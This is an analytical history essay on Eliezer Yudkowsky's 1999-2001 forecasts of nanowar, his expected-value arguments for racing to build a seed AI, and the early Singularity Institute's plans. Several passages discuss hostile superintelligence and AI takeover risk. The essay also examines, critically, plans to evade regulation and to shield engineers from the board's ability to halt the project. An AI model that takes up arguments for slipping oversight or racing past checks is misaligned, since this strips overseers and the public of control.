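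### The forecast of March 1999

Yudkowsky had given bleaker estimates in March 1999, nine months before the Plan, when he told the Extropians that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less." He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence was 2020, and he expected nanowar before 2015. He put the earliest possible dates at 2006 for Elisson, his own proposed seed AI, and 2003 for nanowar.

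AI comes later in both comparisons, by at least five years on the realistic dates and by three on the earliest ones. It could come first only if the AI project went unusually well and the war was delayed. Yudkowsky thought this was possible and wrote, "So we have a chance".

Some later writers have reported this as a forecast of a 70% chance of human extinction from nanotechnology. That inference is understandable, since nanowar was the only disaster to which Yudkowsky gave a date. But he did not say how the remaining 70% or more divided among the possible disasters, which could have included a hostile AI. He also did not say what "making it" meant, so it is unclear whether a war that killed most people and delayed the Singularity by fifty years would have counted as failure.

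*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* more carefully describes his view as a belief that nanotechnology would cause human extinction "by default". The Plan supports this description, since Yudkowsky wrote in it that his projection of the future, if nobody intervened, "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons."

A subscriber named Lyle Burkhead objected to the forecast, writing that the discussion would look bizarre to any outsider and that its participants were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. On 29 March Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed and asked, "So why not a 10% chance, or a 70% chance, or a 95% chance?" He was right that nothing guarantees humanity's survival. That is a reason to take the possibility of destruction seriously, but it doesn't favor any of the three numbers over the others.

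The choice between those numbers mattered because Yudkowsky used the low odds of survival to argue that he could not be "picky" about what kind of Singularity he accepted. Someone who thought humanity had a 90% chance of surviving without hurrying would have had much more reason to be picky.

### Choosing between futures

The Plan also explains how Yudkowsky thought people should make such choices, using a method he called "navigation". For each possible action, you estimate the probability of every future that could follow, multiply each probability by how good that future would be, and add up the results. You then take the action with the highest total.

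Yudkowsky gave an example with two actions. Action 1 has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. With action 2, those chances are 20% and 45%, so it reduces the chance of war by more than it reduces the chance of the Singularity. The chance of some other outcome is 20% under action 1 and 35% under action 2.

The example does not say how good each future is, so it does not settle which action to take. Some values added here for illustration, which are not Yudkowsky's, show what the answer depends on. Let nanowar be worth 0, the Singularity 1, and any other outcome r. The totals are:

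Action 1: (0.30 × 0) + (0.50 × 1) + (0.20 × r) = 0.50 + 0.20r

Action 2: (0.20 × 0) + (0.45 × 1) + (0.35 × r) = 0.45 + 0.35r

Action 2 is better if 0.15r is more than 0.05, that is, if r is more than one third. Setting the Singularity at 1 assumes that the AI would not be hostile.

Most people would probably give r a high value, because "any other outcome" includes a world that stays much as it is now, with neither a war nor a superintelligence, and many would be content with that. Yudkowsky did not think such a world could last. In his early essay he described superintelligence and extinction as two "attractors", or states in which history would settle, however many wars and recoveries came first. In October 1999 he told the Extropians that the only real choice was "between destruction and the unknowable". In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another retrospective essay, he recalled believing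 that if humanity survived, the Singularity would happen.

For someone who believes this, the other outcomes only postpone the choice. If the years in between matter little, r is the chance that a world where the choice is postponed eventually reaches the Singularity and avoids extinction. Setting r requires judging how a later generation would do in the same race.

If every later generation faced the odds of action 1 again until one end or the other was reached, the chance of ending in the Singularity, r, would be 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.30), or 0.625. Action 2 would then be better, by 0.67 to 0.63. If the later generation had only the 30% chance that Yudkowsky gave humanity in March 1999, action 1 would be better, by 0.560 to 0.555.

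In January 1999, Billy Brown argued that civilisation would recover from a nuclear war and reach the Singularity anyway. Yudkowsky replied that the question was whether the survivors would have a better chance the next time, and he guessed that they would not. He thought the industrial base for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, and that public fear of technology would hold back harmless ways of increasing intelligence more than it would hold back nanotechnology. This gives a low value of r and favours pursuing the Singularity at once, but it rests on a guess about the politics of a society rebuilding after a nuclear war.

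Yudkowsky would not have relied on a margin of 0.005. He wrote that he had never done the arithmetic, and that getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough. If small changes in the assumptions changed the advice, he thought navigation was the wrong way to make the decision. By that rule, his example favours neither action until much more is known about r.

The belief that nothing else could last is also open to doubt. If every decade brought at least a 5% chance of either extinction or superintelligence, one or the other would almost certainly happen within a thousand years. But the chance might shrink. If it started at 10% and halved each decade, the total chance of either ever happening would be less than 20%. An international security system like the one Gubrud wanted would be meant to make the risk of war fall in this way. Yudkowsky dismissed the stable advanced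 societies of science-fiction novels as culturally implausible. If he was wrong, and such a society would be about as good as the Singularity, then r is close to 1 and action 2 wins, 0.80 to 0.70.

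## Why trust an untested superintelligence over the alternatives?

Racing to build a superintelligence would save people only if it let them live, and Yudkowsky did not assume it would. In March 2000 he said there was "a significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out". He added that nobody could avoid that chance forever, and that the sooner people faced it, the less likely something else was to kill them first.

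In August 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. His ultimate aim was to serve whatever goals were objectively right, if there were any, and he thought a superintelligence would be better at finding them. But he thought it was his job to know whether he was working against people who wanted humanity to survive, and he had concluded that he was not. He therefore needed arguments about survival that would convince people who cared about it more than he said he did.

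### Den Otter's objection

Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent on the lists was den Otter, who also expected superintelligence and hoped to become superintelligent himself. In March 1999, replying to Yudkowsky's forecast that gave humanity at most a 30% chance, den Otter wrote that Yudkowsky had the dangers the wrong way round. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas nobody could predict or resist a Power. He considered any Power other than himself an unacceptable threat, and argued that a rational person would therefore delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself."

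Yudkowsky answered the same day that, given a choice between "ravenous goo and a Power", he would take his chances on the benevolence of the Power, since it might turn out to be kind and goo had no capacity to spare anyone. This was a fair comparison of the two disasters, but it didn't address den Otter's proposal, which was to delay. On that point, Yudkowsky replied that delay greatly increased the probability of "a killing war".

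In July den Otter wrote that he expected a superintelligence to be hostile. He argued that humans evolved kindness because they are weak and need one another. A superintelligence would need nobody, could remove any kindness its makers had given it, and would see people as a source of future competitors. Yudkowsky accepted much of this, writing that humans would be "bugs" to such minds, which would lack the emotions behind human cooperation. But he thought selfishness was also a product of evolution, and a more complicated one than altruism, so an AI had no particular reason to be selfish.

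Den Otter replied that a mind has to survive to achieve anything else. Yudkowsky countered that a mind that wanted to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die for that goal. His example shows that survival does not serve every goal, but it serves most, and a mind protecting itself for an unselfish purpose could still threaten people.

Yudkowsky's "extremely pessimistic" estimate of the chance of a benevolent AI was 10%, and his "extremely optimistic" estimate of den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload was 1%. He concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. Den Otter asked who would get into a machine that killed you 90% of the time. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter's alternative offered only a 1% chance.

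Yudkowsky's own estimate was 50%, which he described as a coin flip between conflicting pieces of evidence. Four days later he wrote that it was 30% on some days, 10% on others and 70% on still others. Even on the 10% days, he thought AI was "still humanity's best chance for survival."

In January 2000 den Otter wrote that, without hard data, they had to assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky answered. Den Otter replied that he actually thought the risk was much greater, and had used 50% only because it was less controversial. He added that surviving at the mercy of a superintelligence might not be a good life. Two months later Yudkowsky admitted that the 30% figure he had used in the argument came "out of thin air". Den Otter replied that in that case it could be anything.

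### Li's doubt

Yudkowsky had accepted Xiaoguang Li's summary of the case for racing in October 1999, but Li doubted that creating a Power would improve the odds. Li thought the chance of surviving a Singularity was "significantly lower than a coin flip". Because the gap between a Power and its makers would be so large, Li put the chance that humanity would not matter to it at more than 99%, and thought humanity might matter even less to it than a virus particle matters to a person.

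Yudkowsky replied, "I honestly don't know." He would not put the probability of survival below 10% or above 60%, though he might be missing something either way. He was doubtful mainly because the night sky shows no trace of earlier Singularities. Because some galaxies are so old, he thought hundreds of thousands of intelligent species must already have gone through one. If Powers generally consumed everything within reach, one should have consumed the Earth by now, and if they generally helped younger species, one should have come to help. He could think of no outcome that might have happened so many times without leaving a trace.

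This is a reason to distrust confident predictions about Powers, including Li's 99%, but it is weak support for putting the chance of a benevolent one at 10% or more. As den Otter had pointed out in August, intelligent life might be very rare, in which case the empty sky is not evidence of how Powers behave.

### The comparison as a formula

Yudkowsky's reasoning in these exchanges can be put as a formula, though this version is a reconstruction and he did not write it down. Let s be the chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology, g the chance that an AI arriving first is benevolent, and n the chance that humanity survives if nanotechnology arrives first. Then:

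Chance of survival = s × g + (1 − s) × n

Working faster raises s. If nothing else changes, this improves the chance of survival only when g is greater than n. The table shows what happens if a crash programme raises s from 20% to 60%.

| g | n | Survival at s = 20% | Survival at s = 60% | Effect of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 8% | Helps |
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Helps |
| 60% | 5% | 16% | 38% | Helps |
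| 10% | 40% | 34% | 22% | Hurts |
| 30% | 40% | 38% | 34% | Hurts |
| 60% | 40% | 44% | 52% | Helps |

If n is 5%, speed helps across the whole range that Yudkowsky gave Li, so he could think an AI would probably kill everyone and still want it soon. If n is 40%, speed helps only towards the top of his range. His case therefore depended at least as much on his pessimism about nanotechnology as on any confidence in AI.

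Yudkowsky came close to writing the formula in January 2001, in a reply to John Marlow, a subscriber who favoured nanotechnology and opposed AI. He wrote that humanity's chance of survival was the probability that AI came first, times the probability that Friendly AI was possible, times the probability that the first group to create an AI made it Friendly. The product of the last two factors is g. He took n to be almost zero ("If nanotech, we're screwed"), so he left out the second half of the formula.

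A complication in n helps Yudkowsky's case, because people who survived the arrival of nanotechnology would still have to deal with AI later. He told Marlow that anyone with a nanocomputer could create an AI by brute force, with no knowledge or wisdom. If the later AI were no more likely to be benevolent than an early one, n could not be greater than g unless people never built it. So an n of 40% and a g of 10% make sense together only if people could either do without AI or use the extra time to make it much safer.

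### When haste makes the AI worse

The table also assumes that a hurried AI would be as safe as a careful one. Suppose instead that g falls steadily as haste rises, from 60% for a project so relaxed that it has no chance of winning to 10% for one so rushed that it is certain to win. These are the two ends of Yudkowsky's range, used here only for illustration. Then:

g = 0.60 − 0.50s

Chance of survival = s × (0.60 − 0.50s) + (1 − s) × n

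With n at 5%, the chance of survival rises from 5% when s is zero to about 20% when s is 55%, then falls to 10% in an all-out race. With n at 40%, it peaks at 42% when s is only 20%.

In the first case, speed stops helping when g is still 32.5%, more than six times n. Going faster would win the project a few more races, but it would also make the AI more dangerous in all the races the project would have won anyway. Even if nanotechnology meant certain death (n = 0), the best s would be 60%, so a project that cared only about coming first would go too fast.

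Yudkowsky's views in 1999 implied that this trade-off was small. He told Li that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, not because "we mounted a heroic effort". In January 1999 he had told Billy Brown that keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things". If that was right, care made little difference to g and haste did little harm, although haste does make stupid mistakes more likely. In his 2001 version of the argument, survival depended on whether the first group succeeded in making its AI Friendly, which haste could plainly affect.

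The alternatives to racing were to try to raise n, buy time to raise g, or get a superintelligence from a safer source.

### Active shields

The Extropians argued about shields at length in August 1997. Anders Sandberg pointed out that animal immune systems already do a fairly good job against natural invaders that copy themselves, though they use a lot of energy. He thought active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. He imagined a tough outer skin with defenders spread throughout the inside, as in a living body. Eric Watt Forste (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, added that the first self-copying weapons would be crude and should be very easy to counter.

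Yudkowsky was already arguing that attackers would use nuclear weapons against shields. He added that a shield would have to be everywhere, including the air, the water and the Earth's molten core, or hostile machines could establish themselves where it was missing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, agreed, and called the belief that an effective defence must be possible "blind faith".

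By September, Bostrom was comparing such battles to a fight between an island and the sea around it. If both sides had equally good technology, the sea would win, whether the island was a city under siege or a hostile spore. Yudkowsky agreed that personal immune systems could stop spores but not seas. By this reasoning, a shield that already covered the planet would be the sea, and an attacker's first release would be the spore. The shield might work if its builders finished before anyone attacked, but some rival powers might see a planet-wide swarm of another country's machines as an attack in itself.

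Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, thought that a shield powerful enough to work would be extremely dangerous because it might attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, was more hopeful. People had feared that computer viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences improved, and he put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill people by saying that people would respond far more intensely to something that did.

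That answer explains why people would try harder but doesn't show that they would succeed. Makers of antivirus software usually learn about a new virus from the computers it has already infected. Defenders could learn the same way from a small nanotechnology attack, but perhaps not from one designed to kill everyone.

### Arms control

Den Otter's best argument against panic was that more than fifty years after the invention of nuclear weapons, there had been no nuclear war and no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky repeated his answer that nanotechnology would remove the restraints on nuclear war, and added that it would arm too many people. He said only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, but once advanced nanotechnology was common, one person in a laboratory could have a complete arsenal within hours.

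The difference in numbers matters only once the technology has spread. Just after the first assembler was built, a few laboratories or governments would have the technology, and inspectors could at least know whom to inspect. Yudkowsky expected this stage to be short, because he thought almost everything Drexler had described would follow within a year. If the stage lasted ten years, the treaties and inspections that Gubrud wanted would have a better chance.

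Drexler's circle had suggested a way to regulate the work without stopping it. Foresight Institute's *Safety accidents and abuse* proposes letting researchers do any small-scale experiment inside sealed laboratories that let out only information. Only approved products could be built outside, which would give inspectors a clear line between legal and illegal work. The scheme would be most useful against careless companies and private criminals, and much less useful against a government that broke its own rules, which was what Yudkowsky feared most.

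One of Yudkowsky's rules for navigation was that in any large group of people, at least one will do the thing you are worried about. He also advised against getting drawn into political problems at all. Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called the Institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error" and quoted its prediction that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

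The rule about large groups is a good reason not to rely on everyone's restraint. But imperfect arms control can still be useful, since delaying nanotechnology by a little over ten years would have let AI arrive first by Yudkowsky's own dates.

### Giving up the research

Joy's best precedent for giving up dangerous research was biological weapons. The United States stopped developing them without waiting for anyone else, because it realised they would be hard to create but easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. An international convention followed in 1972. Joy thought inspectors could check compliance, though they would have to intrude on businesses and private life on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

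The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But the convention did help make such weapons disreputable, and most countries never built them.

Joy's critics mostly thought he was right to worry. Kurzweil wrote that he often defended Joy against people who called the dangers impossible. But he thought nanotechnology was the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, so a general ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He preferred narrower limits, such as forbidding machines that could copy themselves in the wild. He also liked Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines must receive all their instructions from a secure central computer and stop copying themselves if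 the signal is cut off.

The philosopher Max More was harsher in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling a worldwide ban a "utopian fantasy" and a partial one unilateral disarmament. He argued that a ban would also condemn sick people to die of diseases the new technologies might cure. He accepted that reckless developers would ignore even Kurzweil's narrower limits, and concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster and work on defences against them.

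These replies count against Joy, but they don't support Yudkowsky's race. Max More wanted nanotechnology to speed up, but he also wanted ways to restrain a runaway AI. Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, expected humanity to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes", which implies a high value of n. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos rejected Joy's conclusion for a different reason. He argued in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that Joy had relied on reason alone to predict the future, and that reason alone is a poor guide to it. The same objection applies to a forecast of nanowar.

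James Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

Yudkowsky wrote in February 2001 that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but his remedies were unworkable. In April he explained why with a hypothetical example. Giving up the research has a 1% chance of removing all risk. If it fails, rogue groups do the work in secret and the risk is 60%. Going ahead openly carries a 20% risk. Yudkowsky thought Joy would choose to give up the research because he could not bear to accept any risk to the whole planet, even though the total risk of that choice is 59.4%, almost three times the risk of going ahead openly.

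The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumption that giving up the research has only a 1% chance of working. If that chance were above two in three, with the same risks of 60% and 20%, giving up the research would be the better choice. Few people in 2001 would have thought a permanent worldwide ban that likely to work.

Eugene Leitl, to whom Yudkowsky was replying, wanted researchers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky said he would need an explanation of why slowing down reduced the risk, as detailed as his own explanation of why it increased it. The obvious answer is that a slower project might build a safer AI. With n at 5%, for example, a delay that raised g from 30% to 60% would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 27%, even if it cut the chance of winning the race from 60% to 40%.

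### Escape into space

Den Otter suggested that people could wait out the danger in a basic colony on Mars, which could support them for at least ten years while they continued research into uploading. Yudkowsky called this impractical and put its probability at effectively zero. He thought a self-supporting colony in open space was the most that could be possible, and only with nanotechnology. He also asked why anyone else should help build a refuge from which only den Otter would become a Power.

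Yudkowsky had taken the idea more seriously two years earlier. In August 1997 he proposed a "Directive of Evacuation", under which everyone would leave for space colonies before anybody released nanotechnology. The colonies would be kept apart so that an attack on one would not destroy them all. Nobody had a way to move six billion people, but the proposal shows he had once considered holding nanotechnology back until people were safe.

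Den Otter's better argument was that simpler nanotechnology might make spaceflight cheap before anyone could build a machine advanced enough to copy itself in the wild. He also told Yudkowsky that years or even decades might pass before anyone used nanoweapons in a full-scale war. Yudkowsky believed that almost everything would arrive within a year of the first assembler, which left no time for such delays, but he had no more evidence for his timeline than den Otter did.

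Joy objected that people would probably take their problems with them into space, and asked who would accept responsibility for everyone left behind. Den Otter himself admitted that space would be little help against a hostile AI. Yudkowsky kept survival stations in his Plan as a fallback in case nanotechnology came first.

### Uploading first

Den Otter preferred to turn people into superintelligences before anyone built one from scratch. "At least with uploading you know more or less what you can expect", he wrote. He would start with animals and move on to human volunteers, preferably ones who did not understand how much power uploading could give them. The procedure would leave the brain intact so that volunteers could come back. After uploading, he would test each improvement on a slowed-down copy of himself. A group would upload at the same time so that nobody got ahead, and its kinder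 members would protect everyone still human. He put the chance of survival at better than 10% for humanity and up to 50% for those taking part.

This plan had an advantage over a seed AI, since each step gave people a chance to notice a mistake and go back. Its great weakness was how long it would take. Yudkowsky took his date of 2040 from a paper by Merkle, and said it was for uploading one person in a Manhattan Project-scale effort, using a method he believed would destroy the brain. Den Otter needed a much more advanced method that could upload hundreds or thousands of people at once.

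Yudkowsky also doubted that an upgraded human would be safer than an AI. Human brains did not evolve to have their structure changed, so he thought an upgraded person was far more likely to go mad than a cleanly designed AI. He wrote that he would rather trust an AI than himself. If becoming a Power destroyed all concern for other people, as den Otter believed, it could do that to an uploaded human as easily as to a machine. Den Otter therefore could not condemn AI for this reason while relying on kind uploads to protect everyone else.

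In March 2000, Yudkowsky tried to offer Otter a deal. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a computer network. This AI would let everyone upload and become more intelligent, and would stop them from harming one another. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI with such instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015, while uploading a thousand people at once was not. He admitted a "significant probability" that something would override the instructions.

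Den Otter did not want to depend on one such mind. He wrote that if Yudkowsky was going to build a Sysop anyway, he should build between three and ten and let them act only when a majority agreed, like the multiple computers in an airliner. That would protect people if one of them went wrong by itself, but would help much less if they all had the same design flaw.

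## How did the nanotechnology deadline shape the Institute's plans?

By his own timeline, Yudkowsky had to fit twenty years of AI research into ten, and preferably into five. He wrote in the Plan that a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity "given unlimited time". He wanted a much bigger effort because he thought time was short, and this urgency explains many of the Plan's choices about software, money, law and management.

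### An AI industry

Yudkowsky wanted AI to grow as fast as the Web had in the 1990s. "It'll take an industry," he wrote. He doubted that a private team could achieve that growth, because it would use up its money writing and testing basic tools.

Yudkowsky's first step was to make the core of the AI, which he called Aicore, open source. Anyone could use the code, study it and send in improvements, as programmers did with the Linux operating system. In a closed project, every clever idea makes more work for the same few people, but he thought a good enough idea would attract more programmers to an open one.

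He did not want to rely on volunteers alone, so he planned to develop AI that businesses would pay for, to help people write and debug software. He believed that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would be worth a lot. The work would also lead towards a seed AI, since a program that understood source code might eventually improve its own. Alongside Aicore he planned a new programming language, Flare, which he could hand over to another programmer while he worked on the AI.

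Yudkowsky hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year and to have Aicore doing "something cool" in two or three. He did not expect many users within four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic. But if the project could start an AI gold rush in four years, he wrote, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six."

He reached the four years by adding up estimates for each stage, though he called all his development times wild guesses. The six years were the time left before 2010. He thought detailed schedules for the later stages were pointless, so he gave the hardest part of the project, turning a programming tool into a mind, whatever time remained before nanotechnology was expected to arrive.

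Yudkowsky thought that going this fast could put enormous stress on the economy, and he wanted to speed up uses of AI such as teaching while avoiding those that would cause mass unemployment. An open-source project would have had trouble enforcing that preference, or stopping someone from taking the code and finishing a seed AI carelessly. His own rule about large groups implied that somebody would try. He hoped to steer the work by being technically better than everyone else, but conceded that this gave the Institute influence and not control.

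### Money and patents

Yudkowsky rejected the idea of starting a company. Investors would probably insist on keeping the code secret, and he thought "the planet will probably have fried" before the company made enough money to begin the real project. A nonprofit could publish its work, apply for grants and offer donors a tax deduction. He gave rough figures for what it could do at different levels of funding:

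| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected it to pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up an institute that could accept donations |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers and conventions |
| About $100 million to $1 billion or more | Reaching the Singularity, possibly before nanowar |

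His starting budget was about $100,000, with $300,000 available to last three years. This would have paid for one developer to work on Flare and for him to work on Aicore. The starting budget was at most a thousandth of the amount he thought might win the race. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would supply the rest, and wanted the Institute to become "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire."

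The deadline also made patents a serious threat. If a company patented a method that every AI needed, the American patent would last 20 years, and Yudkowsky expected nanowar before then. Even a five-year patent would have been too long. He proposed a licence requiring anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use the resulting inventions. If a court ruled against the project anyway, programmers overseas could write the disputed parts anonymously, and users could download them from Chinese or Russian servers.

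### Avoiding regulation

Yudkowsky planned to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if that failed, writing that "we may need to go underground." He would move the project abroad if necessary, and he wanted copies of its work kept in several offshore locations. He also wanted the programmers to be ready to hide their identities and submit encrypted code.

He had already changed the design partly for this reason. He had planned to run the final seed AI on computers all over the Internet, but that would have been an obvious target for regulators and protesters, so he switched to rented supercomputers. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. If the Institute could finish the project without that happening, he thought "maybe we should."

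This would have left most people with no say in an experiment that Yudkowsky believed might kill them. He recognised an ethical problem in leaving "the average guy" out, but considered it largely moot because everyone would find out eventually. However, people could find out too late to object, and he was trying to keep objections from having any effect.

Brian Atkins, his co-founder, was less worried about a ban. In an exchange with Eugene Leitl in October 2000, Atkins argued that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw AI software once there was a huge market for it. He also asked whether officials would watch every line of code that every hacker typed. Leitl replied that intelligence also needs hardware, and that without enough of it even perfect software would not exceed the human level. A regulator could therefore concentrate on large computers, at least until nanocomputers made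 the same computing power available to many more people.

### A board that would not lose its nerve

The Institute's own directors also worried Yudkowsky. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run when the board, made up of donors who had thought the Singularity "sounded cool", realises that it is real. The directors lose their nerve or demand changes to the design, such as unworkable versions of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. They might also stop all AI research and switch to uploading.

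Yudkowsky described "the headlong rush for Singularity" as a decision that required maturity, by which he meant facing dangers such as nanowar and accepting necessary risks, including leaving the seed AI alone. He wanted most of the directors to have this maturity, but he thought even a good board should let the engineers decide how to program the AI, and in particular whoever knew the most about it.

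He proposed protecting the engineers by making the whole organisation as open as its code. The Institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and employment contracts would let staff leave together without penalty. If the board interfered too much, the engineers could take the code and start again elsewhere, if they could find funding.

These arrangements would protect a design from frightened directors whether it was good or bad. Yudkowsky's main safeguard was that someone who understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", but the most serious mistakes might not look suicidal to the person making them. He acknowledged that engineers could make mistakes but thought political control would be worse. If nanowar was close, stopping to check could also be fatal, so his confidence in the deadline made it easier to go without a way to halt the project.

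### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race. The longest section in his announcement of the Plan is "If nanotech comes first", which the table of contents lists at 28 kilobytes. The next longest sections are 16 kilobytes each.

He put the survival of the species ahead of saving any particular people, himself included. If some intelligent life remained in the Solar System, he thought somebody would eventually build an AI. He therefore wanted survival stations, probably in space, that could support their inhabitants indefinitely and allow a small population to grow. The stations had to be away from any fighting and in place before anyone had military nanotechnology.

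Since Yudkowsky thought a self-supporting colony would need nanotechnology, the builders would have had to launch the stations in the short interval between the first assemblers and the first nanotech weapons. He proposed doing as much of the design as possible in advance, perhaps starting with a paper on what a station would need.

Yudkowsky thought the most effective fallback was to design a "brute-force" seed AI and keep it ready for the first nanocomputers. A brute-force program makes up for poor judgement by trying a huge number of possibilities. His example was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, which would make it about a billionth as smart. IBM's figure was about 200 million positions a second, but the lower number doesn't change his point that speed can make up for very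 poor judgement.

Chess is an easy case for brute force because the rules are fixed and it is clear who has won. A seed AI would have to judge whether a change to its own design was an improvement, which is much harder to check. Yudkowsky knew this was unresolved, but he thought human evolution, which produced intelligence without understanding it, made the idea "worth a shot".

The attraction was that humanity would have to survive with nanotechnology for only slightly longer than it took to build nanocomputers. Yudkowsky expected nanocomputers to come soon, since people might need them to make an assembler. He thought the Institute could buy them on the open market or get them from Zyvex, which he expected to share them with fellow transhumanists. He wanted Zyvex to know who the Singularitarians were before it made its breakthrough, and thought an endorsement from Drexler might help.

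But being on good terms with Zyvex would not have got the Institute a nanocomputer if the US government had confiscated the company's work, a scenario he had imagined in August 1999.

If the brute-force AI failed, the next option was what Yudkowsky called "emergency neurotranscendence". Surgeons or machines would attach tiny devices to a person's brain cells to increase the brain's power, hoping to produce someone who could write the AI or deal with the crisis another way. The procedure required machines that could work safely inside the body, which he expected to arrive after the weapons. The project would have to design them beforehand, trust whoever controlled the technology, or "cut a lot of corners on safety."

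A gentler proposal was to train people to notice their own rationalisations by watching scans of their brains. Yudkowsky hoped this might make some of them very hard to corrupt, so that a desperate government could safely give them control of nanotechnology. He called this a "fringe probability" and mentioned it mainly because he thought such people would be nice to have anyway.

His last fallback plan was for a nuclear war that started before anyone had nanoweapons. He could see no way to improve the survivors' odds in the next race except to preserve knowledge of AI and computer hardware. He suggested an "Australian Backup Initiative", since Australia had a good chance of surviving, and a time capsule that could last a thousand years. This was at least cheap, and it addressed the problem he had raised with Billy Brown, that the next generation might do no better.

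### The nanocomputer request

In March 2000 Yudkowsky turned the brute-force plan into advice for someone trying to prevent nanowar. Yudkowsky (2000) recommended delaying nanowar until nanocomputers had existed for at least two years, and developing nanocomputers as fast as possible. He also wanted nanocomputers to reach him and three established researchers: Douglas Lenat, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Hans Moravec. If governments regulated the machines, he wrote, "four or five licenses" would be enough.

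He specified the hardware he wanted:

| Operations per second | Memory in bytes | What he thought it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁴ | The minimum he needed, probably too little for brute force |
| 10²¹ | 10¹⁶ | A mind with 100 times human capacity, running at 100 times human speed |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | An evolving population of minds |

The second row has 10,000 times the speed of the first and 100 times the memory, so he apparently took the first to be about equal to one human brain. (He described the step between the two rows as "an order of magnitude", which would be only tenfold.) By that measure, the third row could hold 100,000 human-sized minds, each running at 100 times human speed. The fastest supercomputer of early 2000 performed just over 2 × 10¹² operations a second, so even his minimum was about 40,000 times as fast.

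This advice makes sense only if an AI produced by brute force would be better than nanowar. Yudkowsky proposed using the largest machine to evolve minds by making many variants, keeping those that performed best and repeating the process. He would not have to understand how the resulting minds worked, so he would have little idea what goals they had. He later saw cheap computing power as a danger in itself.

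### What reached the Institute

The Institute dropped much of the Plan almost immediately. In the note he added after the founding, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not currently intend to work in the open. A private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

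The note does not mention any change in the nanotechnology deadline. Yudkowsky had thought a private team would be too slow to beat it, so he must have become much more optimistic about the AI. Closing the code also weakened his protection against a nervous board, since engineers who left could no longer count on taking a public copy with them.

Some of the Plan survived. According to Timelines, the Institute launched the Flare project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003. That April Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers". The wealthy Silicon Valley donor he had hoped for appeared at the end of 2005, when the investor Peter Thiel agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations.

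In October 2000, the Institute's web page "An Introduction to the Singularity" gave a best guess that the AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The Institute offered these dates as a forecast that depended on research and funding, and the passage doesn't mention nanotechnology or a date by which the AI had to be ready. The Plan's target of 2010 was close to the forecast, but it was the date by which the AI was needed, whether or not anyone could finish it by then.

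The page was also more reassuring about the AI. The Institute answered "Yes", for its own design, to the question of whether superhuman minds would be friendly to humanity, and added that it would not exist if it believed otherwise. Seven months earlier, Yudkowsky had written that there was a significant chance AIs would wipe people out. He may have thought his newer design was safer, but the page he wrote did not mention that he had recently argued for building AI even at poor odds.

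From 2000 to 2006, the Institute stated its purpose on its tax returns as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, without mentioning nanotechnology. The next two versions, as Timelines quotes them, do not mention it either. The version used from 2010 to 2012 refers to humanity "surviving future technological advances", which is broad enough to include nanotechnology. A purpose on a tax form is only a sentence or two long, so it shows what the Institute said it would do but not everything that motivated its founders.

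In October 2002 the Institute took down the old introduction on its website because it was out of date and put up 12 short articles for newcomers. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, listed nanotechnology and uploading among their topics.

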